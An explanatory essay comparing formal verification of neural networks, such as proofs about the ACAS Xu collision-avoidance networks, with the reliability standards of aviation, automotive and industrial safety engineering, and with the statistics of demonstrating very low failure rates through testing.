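# Formal guarantees for AI systems and the reliability standards of safety-critical engineering

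## What does it mean to guarantee something about an AI system?

A formal guarantee is a statement, proved mathematically from stated assumptions, about everything a system can do in a stated set of circumstances. For example, a guarantee might be that a neural network that advises drones on avoiding collisions never outputs the all-clear while another aircraft is close and flying straight at the drone. Computer scientists have worked on such proofs for small networks since about 2010. Since 2020 they have also run a yearly contest for verifiers, the programs that search for the proofs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest round.

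Safety-critical engineering has an older practice, in which makers of flight software, car brakes and emergency shutdown systems follow standards such as DO-178C (airborne software), ISO 26262 (road vehicles) and IEC 61508 (electronic safety equipment in general). These standards govern how makers show that dangerous failures will be rare enough, in some cases against a numerical target. A proof about a network is a different kind of claim from a low failure rate, so comparing the two takes care.

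### Networks and language models

Once training is over, a neural network is a fixed function: numbers go in, numbers come out, and the same input gives the same output. The numbers pass through layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. Much of the work on verification concerns one such function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, an early and much-cited verification method, write the values of layer i as

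V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i),

where W_i holds the weights and B_i the biases. Training picks these numbers so that the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes the function by hand, so nobody can simply read off how it behaves away from the examples.

A toy network, adapted from an example by Katz and colleagues, shows why proof is possible even when testing every input is not. It has one input, x, and two hidden nodes that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and its output is their sum. Suppose we want to show that the output lies between 0 and 1 whenever x does. Testing a thousand values would leave infinitely many untested, but we can prove the claim for all of them at once, because when x ≥ 0 the first node gives x and the second gives 0, so the output is x. Larger networks are harder to verify because each ReLU can be on or off, so n of them allow up to 2^n combinations.

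A language model is also a neural network. It takes text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Separate code then chooses a token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The network is a fixed function, but the random draw makes the text vary from run to run. A guarantee about the text must therefore cover every sequence the draw could produce or bound the probability of a bad one.

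### Four kinds of assurance for one adviser

The standard example in this field is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored its rules in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory. Researchers then compressed the table into 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. The networks are an early prototype, but the 2026 contest for verification tools still included 186 problems about them.

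Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five options: "clear of conflict", weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn, and strong right turn. The system advises the option with the lowest score and issues new advice every second. It chooses which of the 45 networks to run based on the previous advice and the number of seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

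People could claim four quite different things about this adviser. The 95% and the 1 in 10,000 below are invented for illustration.

| Kind of assurance | Wording for the adviser | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof over all inputs in a set | For every input with the intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, nearly dead ahead and closing fast, the network's output is not "clear of conflict" | One input in that set that gives "clear of conflict" |
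| Statistical bound | With 95% confidence, at most 1 in 10,000 encounters drawn from the drone's real traffic ends in a near collision | Near collisions in further encounters at a rate well above the bound; a biased sample would remove its basis |
| Enforcement at run time | In the same head-on situation "clear of conflict" never reaches the autopilot, because a monitor replaces it with a strong turn | One "clear of conflict" that gets past the monitor |
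| Measured success rate | Of 1.5 million simulated encounters, all but 17 ended without a near collision | A miscount, or a fault in the simulator |

The proof in the table is a real one. Katz and colleagues call the statement property 3 and define its set of inputs exactly: a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, an angle within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, an intruder heading of at least 3.10 radians relative to the drone (almost directly opposite), a drone speed of at least 980 feet per second and an intruder speed of at least 960 feet per second. They proved it for 42 of the networks, using just under eight hours of computing in total. The proof covers all of the infinitely many inputs in the set, but none outside it, such as an intruder at 1,801 feet.

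A proof can also establish bounds on a probability. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) presents a way to compute lower and upper bounds on the probability that a neural network violates a property. The result depends on how likely the analyst assumes each input to be, an assumption that a yes-or-no proof does not need.

A statistical bound is inferred from a sample. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write it as P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, where ε is the highest error rate allowed and δ is the risk that an unlucky sample has made the system look better than it is. A confidence of 95% means that the procedure, repeated on fresh samples, would give a false bound at most one time in twenty. They consider this weaker than a deterministic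 proof, but think deterministic proof is infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. That is too strong as a general rule, since property 3 was proved deterministically. They are probably right about a car in city traffic, where nobody can write down the set of possible inputs.

Run-time enforcement removes the need to prove that the network itself is safe. The guarantee covers the network and its monitor together, so it can hold even if the network is poor. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, used monitors of this kind, known as shields, in simulated self-driving cars to prevent collisions with other road users. Some of the shields were deterministic and others probabilistic. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a monitor strict enough to warn about every input would make any network safe but reduce its performance. They also distinguish monitors that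 check a clear written rule from monitors that have only samples of good and bad behaviour. For a monitor built from samples, the guarantee is again statistical.

The figure of 17 comes from *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022), which defines a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and found an average of 17.07 near collisions per batch. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average fell to 0.07. These averages describe past runs, and applying them to future flights requires a sampling argument, which turns the measurement into a statistical bound. The runs also missed whole classes of failure. In all 150 million same-altitude simulations, no near collision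 involved a drone flying faster than about 452 feet per second, but a systematic search found one at 881.6 feet per second.

### What a guarantee is made of

Every guarantee has a specification (a precise statement of what the system must or must not do), a model of the system, a set of assumptions, and a checker that somebody has to trust. Any one of these can be wrong even when the others are correct.

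A specification can forbid behaviour that poses no danger. Property 2 of Katz and colleagues requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone. Their verifier found violations in 35 networks, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice.

The opposite case is more worrying. Property 3 holds, but it concerns a single piece of advice, and the adviser is meant to keep aircraft apart over a whole encounter. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) argues that a safety proof must include the motion of the aircraft. Bak and Tran included that motion and usually found near collisions within a minute of computing. In one, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the adviser turned it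 back toward that path.

They found these failures under generous assumptions: an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, perfect sensors, and a drone that follows every turn instantly and exactly. A failure under such conditions is strong evidence against the system, since a real system would have to cope with much more, but a proof under the same conditions is worth less for that reason. Bak and Tran also proved that no near collision can occur for drone speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. However, this proof models a modified adviser that rounds positions to steps of 250 feet, speeds to 50 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees before the network runs, and it checks the separation only once a second. The result does not carry over to the original networks, which receive unrounded inputs.

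A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true one. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "proved" is complete. For safety, unsoundness is the worse fault because an unsound verifier can certify a dangerous system, whereas an incomplete one leaves some true properties unproved.

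A complete method is certain to reach an answer only if it has enough time. The method of Katz and colleagues is complete in theory, but for property 1 it timed out on 4 of the 45 networks, leaving open whether the property holds for them. The proof that the method is sound also assumes exact arithmetic, while the program uses rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues limit the accumulated rounding error but acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

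Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Ladner and colleagues list eight of the 13 entrants in the 2026 contest as having at least one result that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The winner, which solved 3,164 problems, had one such result, while an entrant whose developer describes it as unfinished had 955. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. One set of 100 problems has answers known in advance, so false verdicts on them can be spotted immediately. Eventually, the organisers want every verdict of "proved" to come with a proof that a separate program could check.

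### Per hour, per demand, per input

Failure rates come in different units. A rate per hour suits equipment that runs continuously. A probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a function fails when it is needed, suits a protective function that is mostly idle, such as an emergency shutdown. Machine learning researchers usually count errors per input.

Bensalem and colleagues connect the last two. They define the error of a network N as

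G = Σ_x 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] · O(x),

where f(x) is the right answer, the bracket counts 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, and O(x) is the probability that input x comes up in use. Engineers call O the operational profile. Bensalem and colleagues equate G with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. That works if each input is one demand. For the turn adviser the natural demand is an encounter, and an encounter contains many inputs.

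Suppose, for illustration, that each piece of advice has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. The adviser issues 3,600 pieces in an hour of continuous operation, so the expected number of wrong ones is 0.0036 per hour. One of Bak and Tran's collision scenarios lasts 159 seconds, which gives an expected number of about 0.00016 per encounter. If a drone meets one such encounter in every hundred hours of flight, the figure becomes 0.0000016 per flight hour. The two hourly figures differ by a factor of more than 2,000 for the same network, so either one is incomplete without a statement of how often the adviser runs and how often an encounter arises.

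Even then the conversion is loose, because successive inputs in an encounter resemble each other and errors may come in clusters. The chance of at least one wrong piece of advice in those 159 seconds could be anywhere from one in a million, if the errors always come together, to about 159 in a million, if they never do. A wrong turn may also do no harm if the next second's advice corrects it. The same problem arises on a larger scale with language models, where an error rate of one in a million per token allows up to one faulty answer in a thousand when answers are a thousand tokens long.

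A yes-or-no proof does not give a failure rate. It establishes what happens within a set of inputs, but not how often real inputs fall in that set. Counterexamples do not give a rate either. For one adviser network, *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports at least 23,547 inputs that violate property 2 when inputs are specified to three decimal places, whereas an ordinary verifier would return only one. The larger number indicates how widespread the violation is, but calculating a failure rate would still require the operational profile.

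This leads to three questions, to be answered in order. What can anyone guarantee about an AI system today, and under which assumptions? How do those guarantees compare with what the standards for aircraft, cars and industrial plants require? What would have to change, in the systems or in the engineering around them, for an AI component to meet those requirements?

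## What do safety-critical standards demand of software and hardware?

Safety engineers decide how often a failure can be tolerated based on the harm it could do. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety equipment, has four grades for this, called safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Ladkin (2008) describes how Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses the standard to judge whether a system's risk has been reduced as far as is reasonably practicable, as English law requires. Aviation regulators use their own scale, which grades "failure conditions", the states of the aircraft that failures or errors cause, and sets a limit for each grade.

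The per-demand SIL ranges below come from *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a presentation by the 61508 Association, and the hourly ranges come from a poster by PR electronics, an equipment maker. The aviation figures come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advice from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to airliner makers on how to show that their systems are safe enough. A figure of 10^-9 means one in a billion.

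| Grade | Chance of failure per demand | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| IEC 61508, SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| IEC 61508, SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| IEC 61508, SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |
| Airliner, minor condition | – | 10^-5 to 10^-3 |
| Airliner, major condition | – | 10^-7 to 10^-5 |
| Airliner, hazardous condition | – | 10^-9 to 10^-7 |
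| Airliner, catastrophic condition | – | 10^-9 or less |

The two SIL columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is roughly the number of hours in a year (8,760). If a chemical plant needs its emergency shutdown once a year, and the shutdown fails once in 10,000 demands, the plant goes unprotected at a rate of about 10^-8 per hour. So for a function needed about once a year, the two columns set roughly the same reliability requirement.

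In the aviation rows, the upper end of each range is the limit. A minor condition might slightly increase the crew's workload, and a major one might significantly reduce the safety margin. A hazardous condition could kill or seriously injure a small number of people, or overload the crew so much that they can't be relied on. A catastrophic one means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The hourly figure is a fleet average, calculated by dividing the number of times the condition is expected to occur in the whole life of all aircraft of the type by their total flying hours. The limits are approximate. For a catastrophic condition, the FAA accepts a figure within a factor of three of 10^-9 as still "on the order of" 10^-9.

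### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure of 10^-9 per flying hour goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flying hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That set a limit of 10^-7 per hour for all system faults together. Checking that total for a whole aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, 10^-9 per hour.

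Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, derives the same number another way. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours. If there are a hundred possible catastrophic conditions, each with a probability of 10^-9 per flight hour, the expected number of catastrophic events over the fleet's lifetime is about one, and each condition has about a 1% chance of occurring in that time.

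He points out that recent aircraft types sell in the thousands. By the same calculation, a fleet of 5,000 flying at the same rate for as long, with every condition exactly at its limit, would have about 50 catastrophic events. The FAA's answer is that the figures are not targets for the accident rate. It keeps them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It also warns that a calculated probability that meets 10^-9 is not enough if experience shows that the condition can happen.

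A separate rule requires designers to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and to ensure that no such failure is catastrophic. They therefore reach 10^-9 by combining parts. Two independent channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail within the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred takes out both channels, perhaps through a shared power supply, the rate of losing both rises to 10^-7, a hundred times the limit. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Failures in two copies of the same neural network would presumably count as a single failure, since both copies give the same wrong answer to the same input.

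Backups can also fail without anyone noticing. For a hidden fault that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, one accepted practice is to keep its failure rate multiplied by the time between checks at or below 1 in 1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours.

### Random failures and systematic failures

These calculations require a failure rate for each part, and engineers have one for physical parts. Suppose a relay that shuts a valve in an emergency fails dangerously once in a million hours, and nobody notices until the next test. With yearly tests, a failed relay goes unnoticed for half a year on average, or 4,380 hours. The chance that the relay is already broken when an emergency comes is about 0.0044, within the SIL 2 range. Monthly tests reduce it to about 0.0004, within the SIL 3 range.

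Software has no comparable rate. If a programmer mistypes one limit in the shutdown code, the code is wrong from the first day and will fail every time the pressure reaches that limit. A monthly test at some other pressure will never reveal the error. Engineers call this a systematic failure because it comes from a mistake and recurs whenever the same conditions do, whereas random hardware failures come from wear and physical disturbance. There is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors, according to *Introduction to DO-178C* by Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools to aircraft makers.

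Standards therefore treat the two differently. The SIL calculation covers random hardware failure, but a good result is not enough to earn the grade. According to ABB's *SIL Methodology*, a maker must also meet limits on the system's architecture and show "systematic capability", which is evidence that development was careful enough to keep mistakes out. ISO 26262 makes a similar division for cars, limiting the rate of random failures in hardware but setting no such rate for software. Its grades run from ASIL (automotive safety integrity level) A to D, and the stricter ones combine the hardware limit with minimum shares of faults that the hardware must detect or tolerate.

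Engineers could exhaustively test early, simple aircraft systems for design errors, but they may be unable even to list all the states of a complex one. For complex systems the FAA therefore accepts "development assurance" instead of direct measurement of design errors. Development assurance is a planned programme for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation, and it must be more rigorous when a malfunction could have worse effects. Chips can contain design errors too, and DO-254 is the equivalent guidance for airborne electronic hardware. A processor on an airliner thus needs both a failure rate for its physical wear and a development record for its design.

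Nobody verifies a numerical failure rate for aircraft software. Summaries of DO-178C, the aviation guidance for software, tend to put a failure rate next to each software level, as the table in Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* does, so a reader can easily conclude that the software has been shown to fail less than once in a billion hours. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want regulators to set a maximum failure probability for AI systems, and they cite aviation as proof that verifiable numerical thresholds can work for highly complex systems. They correctly describe 10^-9 as a requirement on aircraft functions, but aviation is a weaker precedent than they suggest because software is the part of the aircraft that most resembles AI.

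### What Level A asks for

RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed the aircraft software standard DO-178C in 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013. It updates DO-178B, from 1992, without rewriting it. Before the standard applies, each piece of software is assigned a level in a separate safety assessment, based on how its malfunction could affect the aircraft. The levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Rushby counts 66 objectives in DO-178B for Level A, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D. Developers must meet the objectives but have some freedom in how they do so.

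Suppose, for example, that the safety assessment leads to a system requirement for a warning when an aircraft is about to land with its wheels up. The software team turns this into a high-level requirement to sound the warning if the landing gear is not locked down and either the aircraft is below 500 feet or its flaps are in the landing position. Low-level requirements then specify details such as which signals to read and how often, and a programmer writes the code from them.

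At Level A, the team must be able to trace every link in this chain in both directions. Each system requirement must lead down to code and tests, and each piece of code must lead back up to a requirement (Zietsman, 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*). Code that traces to no requirement counts as a defect even if it works correctly. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, sets out how the checks on the requirements themselves accumulate from level to level. At Level D, high-level requirements must comply with the system requirements, be accurate and consistent, and be traceable. Level C adds that they must be verifiable, and Level B that they must suit the computer that will run the software.

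Testing comes next. The team writes its tests from the requirements, runs them, and measures how much of the code they exercised. Level A sets the strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For each condition in a decision, the tests must show that changing that condition alone can change the outcome. The landing warning has three conditions, which allow eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

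| Test | Gear not locked | Below 500 feet | Landing flaps | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the gear, tests 1 and 3 only in the height, and tests 3 and 4 only in the flaps, and the warning changes each time. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy a weaker measure, which requires only that the warning go both on and off. But if the programmer reversed the flaps condition, so that the code checked for flaps that are not in the landing position, those two tests would still pass. Test 3 would fail, because the warning would sound when it should stay silent.

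Rushby thinks MC/DC has benefits beyond thorough testing. Because the tests come from the requirements but have to cover the branches of the code, the requirements must be nearly as detailed as the code. If no test based on a requirement can reach some piece of code, that code is either dead or performs a function nobody asked for.

A few inputs would achieve full coverage of a neural network's code while revealing very little about the weights, which determine its behaviour. The code for a ReLU contains one decision, whether its input is above zero, and every node can reuse that code. Tracing is not much more informative, because nobody derived any individual weight from a requirement. Certification bodies are now drafting separate rules for machine learning for reasons like these.

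### Independence, tools and proof

Someone outside the development team must carry out some of the checks, and the number of such checks grows with the level. The FAA's own staff cannot oversee all the work, so it relies heavily on "designated engineering representatives", whom it approves but whom the manufacturers employ. Rushby admits that this can look like a fox guarding a henhouse, but these representatives know the system better than an outsider could, and there are more of them. He worried, however, that companies were outsourcing software to firms with no tradition of safety work, whose representatives were outside consultants and might know less about the system.

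DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, covers how to qualify the tools that teams use to develop and verify software. A development tool such as a compiler can introduce an error into the software, while a verification tool can only fail to find one. Qualifying a development tool is so laborious that most teams leave their compiler unqualified and test the executable code instead. DO-178B had light requirements for verification tools because people did not use them to skip other checks. DO-178C adds a class with stricter requirements for verification tools whose results justify skipping another step.

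Replacing tests of a neural network with a proof would require a verifier that meets those stricter demands. Current practice is a long way from that, given how many verifiers returned faulty results in the 2026 contest. According to Zietsman, a team that changes a qualified tool must also qualify it again to the extent that the change matters, and a team that moves it to a new environment must show that the new environment is equivalent.

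DO-333, another companion document, sets conditions for using mathematical proof. The method must be sound, and the model it analyses must be conservative, meaning that it allows everything the real software can do and possibly more. An analysis that meets both conditions can raise false alarms but cannot miss an error of the kind it checks for. The verifier that proved property 3 of the collision adviser uses rounded arithmetic, so it would need a further argument to meet these conditions. Getting credit for proof in place of testing has been hard even for conventional software. Rushby blames DO-178B's wording, which often calls specifically for a "test". A better reason for caution is that a proof that the landing warning is correct could replace the thorough testing but would not by itself reveal dead code elsewhere in the program. A team that drops MC/DC therefore has to find dead code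 some other way.

### Does the process deliver the reliability?

None of these steps measures a failure rate, yet the level follows from how rare a failure has to be. Why should more evidence of correctness make software fail less often? Rushby offers an answer based on earlier work by reliability researchers. Call software perfect if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Then

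P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, given imperfect).

Careful development lowers the probability that software is imperfect, P(imperfect), and testing puts an upper bound on how often imperfect software fails. Nuclear regulators give no credit for careful development, so they set P(imperfect) to 1 and ask for enough random testing to show a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 per demand. If they accepted that good development brings P(imperfect) below 1 in 10, tests would only need to show a failure probability below 1 in 100 for the same overall failure probability.

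Aviation takes the opposite approach and assumes that imperfect software will fail, which sets the second factor to 1. Reliability then depends entirely on the development process. If Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, that process must keep the chance of a dangerous flaw to about one in a billion.

Rushby does not believe that. He knew of no passenger crash attributed to a software error, but he knew of one accident with serious injuries and several incidents that involved software. That software had flown for far less than a billion hours, so he put the true failure rate at perhaps 10^-7 per hour, or worse. He then guessed that the heavy testing of complete aircraft, for which makers claim no credit under DO-178B, shows that imperfect software fails less than once in a thousand demands. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous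 flaw. The estimate is rough, as he says, and it mixes failures per hour with failures per demand. Still, it seems much more believable that one carefully developed program in 10,000 has a dangerous flaw than one in a billion.

The formula is unfavourable to neural networks. Bak and Tran found near collisions in the ACAS Xu adviser, so P(imperfect) is 1 for that system, at least as they modelled it, and any claim that it rarely fails would have to be based on measured performance.

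The safety record is nonetheless very good. Levy and Perl still report in 2026 that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. It is less clear how much of this record is due to the standard. Rushby lists other possible causes: the industry investigates every accident, new aircraft closely resemble old ones, and a few experienced companies do most of the work. Adopting DO-178C would not give another industry any of these advantages. Holloway and Graydon add that the committee behind DO-178C agreed on the need for nearly all its objectives but rarely on the reasons for them. It is therefore risky to drop or replace an objective that does not fit a neural network, because nobody can be sure what it contributed.

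According to Rushby, essentially all known failures of flight software came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. The DO-178C process seems good at making code do what its requirements state. Holloway and Graydon explain that it can do no more than that because it takes its requirements and levels from the separate safety assessment. If a requirement is dangerous, following the guidance may produce a correct implementation of it.

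They published this in January 2018. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft then crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft had a function called MCAS (the manoeuvring characteristics augmentation system), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control.

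The code met its requirements, but those requirements and the safety assessment behind them were flawed. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as a major failure condition because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract it. A major condition may occur as often as once in 100,000 flight hours, and the ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions. The misjudgement about pilots therefore made the numerical limit 10,000 times looser than the limit for a catastrophic condition, and removed the rule that would have forbidden dependence on a single sensor.

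Defenders of DO-178C can reply that the 737 MAX is not a counterexample, because its software met its requirements and the errors were made in work that DO-178C does not govern. I think they are right about what the standard covers, but their reply makes the safety record less impressive. "No crash attributed to software failure" then excludes only crashes caused by code that departed from its requirements, not those caused by code that followed bad ones.

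Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. As Congress instructed, the FAA's 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and the time pilots take to respond. Manufacturers must now check that crews will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time. But the FAA still does not consider it feasible to assign a probability to crew error, so assumptions like the one that failed on the 737 MAX remain a matter of judgement.

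## How low a failure rate can testing demonstrate?

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. After n clean trials, a tester can rule out any p that would have made such a record unlikely, say less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln(0.05) is very nearly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So n failure-free trials put a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. A thousand clean trials give a limit of 0.003. A single failure among them would raise it to about 0.0047.

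The same formula works for hours of operation. To show that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, the limit for a catastrophic condition on an airliner, a tester needs 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years on one unit, or 342 years on a thousand units. The fleet of a hundred aircraft in Rushby's calculation flies about 10 million hours in its life, and if none of those hours included a failure, that would show only that the failure rate is below 3 × 10^-7 per hour. Even 5,000 aircraft, flying without a failure at the same rate for the same 33 years, would show only that it is below 6 × 10^-9 per hour.

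Limits on failures per demand are far easier to demonstrate. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites draft British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 demands without a failure, or three and a half days on a simulator that runs one demand every ten seconds. IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, but another part of the standard warns that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

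### Debugging, faster tests and backup versions

Engineers have looked for ways around this arithmetic for decades. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the main ones in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour flight.

One approach is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli used data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures and found that the program would meet the target only after 23 faults were fixed, assuming it handles ten inputs a second. The 23rd fault would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

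Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves the software less. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule that out except another long run without failure. Retraining a neural network probably makes this problem worse, since it can change all the weights at once.

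Running the tests faster than real time works better, at least for systems that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at a tenth of a second per test input, a system that receives one input a day needs about 1.3 years of testing to reach the target, while one that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years. Testing could therefore show that a neural network that gives advice once a day meets the target, especially since testers can run many copies in parallel. They would still have to check whether each answer was right, which can take longer than producing it.

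Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the versions fail independently, then two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers make similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program, run on a million inputs, failed together much more often than independence would predict. One likely reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Neural networks trained on the same data presumably also share hard inputs.

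If the versions do not fail independently, testers have to measure joint failures directly, which takes as long as before. Two versions that fail together once in 10 million hours, far more often than the aviation limit allows, would most likely show no joint failure in a hundred years of testing.

### What a clean record predicts

The 95% in the 3/n limit describes the test and is not the probability that this system is safe. To get such a probability, Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior (a probability for each possible failure rate before the test) and update it with the results. For an observer who starts with no opinion, which they represent by treating all rates as equally plausible, t₀ hours without failure give

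P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

So a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of lasting a billion hours is about one in a million.

An observer who already has a good opinion of the developers can claim a lower failure rate, but mostly because of that opinion. Littlewood and Strigini consider a requirement that a system have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, when the test can last only a thousand. Under one prior just strong enough to meet this requirement, a thousand hours of testing without a failure raises the system's chance of lasting a million hours from 46% to 50%.

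The developers' track record could support that opinion only if it were very long. If we start with no knowledge of their success rate, then after n successes in n projects the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes therefore leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next project fails. Rushby's rough estimate of the chance of a dangerous flaw in flight software is 1 in 10,000. To reach that figure from track record alone, the developers would need about 10,000 successful projects, all relevantly similar.

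Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, offer a partial way out called conservative Bayesian inference. They worry that anyone forced to write down a complete prior will fill it with assumptions that they cannot defend. Their method needs little more than one number, θ, the assessor's confidence before road testing that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal, ε. It then uses whichever prior fits that belief and gives the least favourable result. With no failures, the worst case puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε, and the rest on a rate just above the limit p that the assessor hopes to establish. Bayes' theorem then gives the number of clean trials needed for confidence c, approximately

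n = ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues apply this to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and the engineering goal is a rate a hundred times lower. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. One who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million. The 3/n limit requires 275 million.

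The formula also shows how strongly the amount of testing required depends on the prior. If θ is already 95%, the logarithm is zero and the assessor needs no miles. No amount of driving can support a claim of a failure rate below ε, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates. For the aviation limit, an assessor with 90% prior confidence in a goal of 10^-10 per hour would need about 830 million hours of testing, or 95,000 years on one unit. This is nearly three-quarters less than the test would take without the prior, but it is still impossible.

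The argument therefore depends on what justifies θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, the record of similar systems, and proofs about a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car without using machine learning. These sources are reasonable, but none is easy to convert into a percentage. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong. Boeing's assessment of MCAS is an example.

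### Driving to a safety claim

The figure of 275 million miles comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and they would have to do it without a death. If the cars' death rate equalled that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same fleet, and involve about 96 deaths.

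This target is lenient compared with aviation's. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate from human driving is about 2.7 × 10^-7 per hour, roughly 270 times the limit for one catastrophic failure condition on an airliner.

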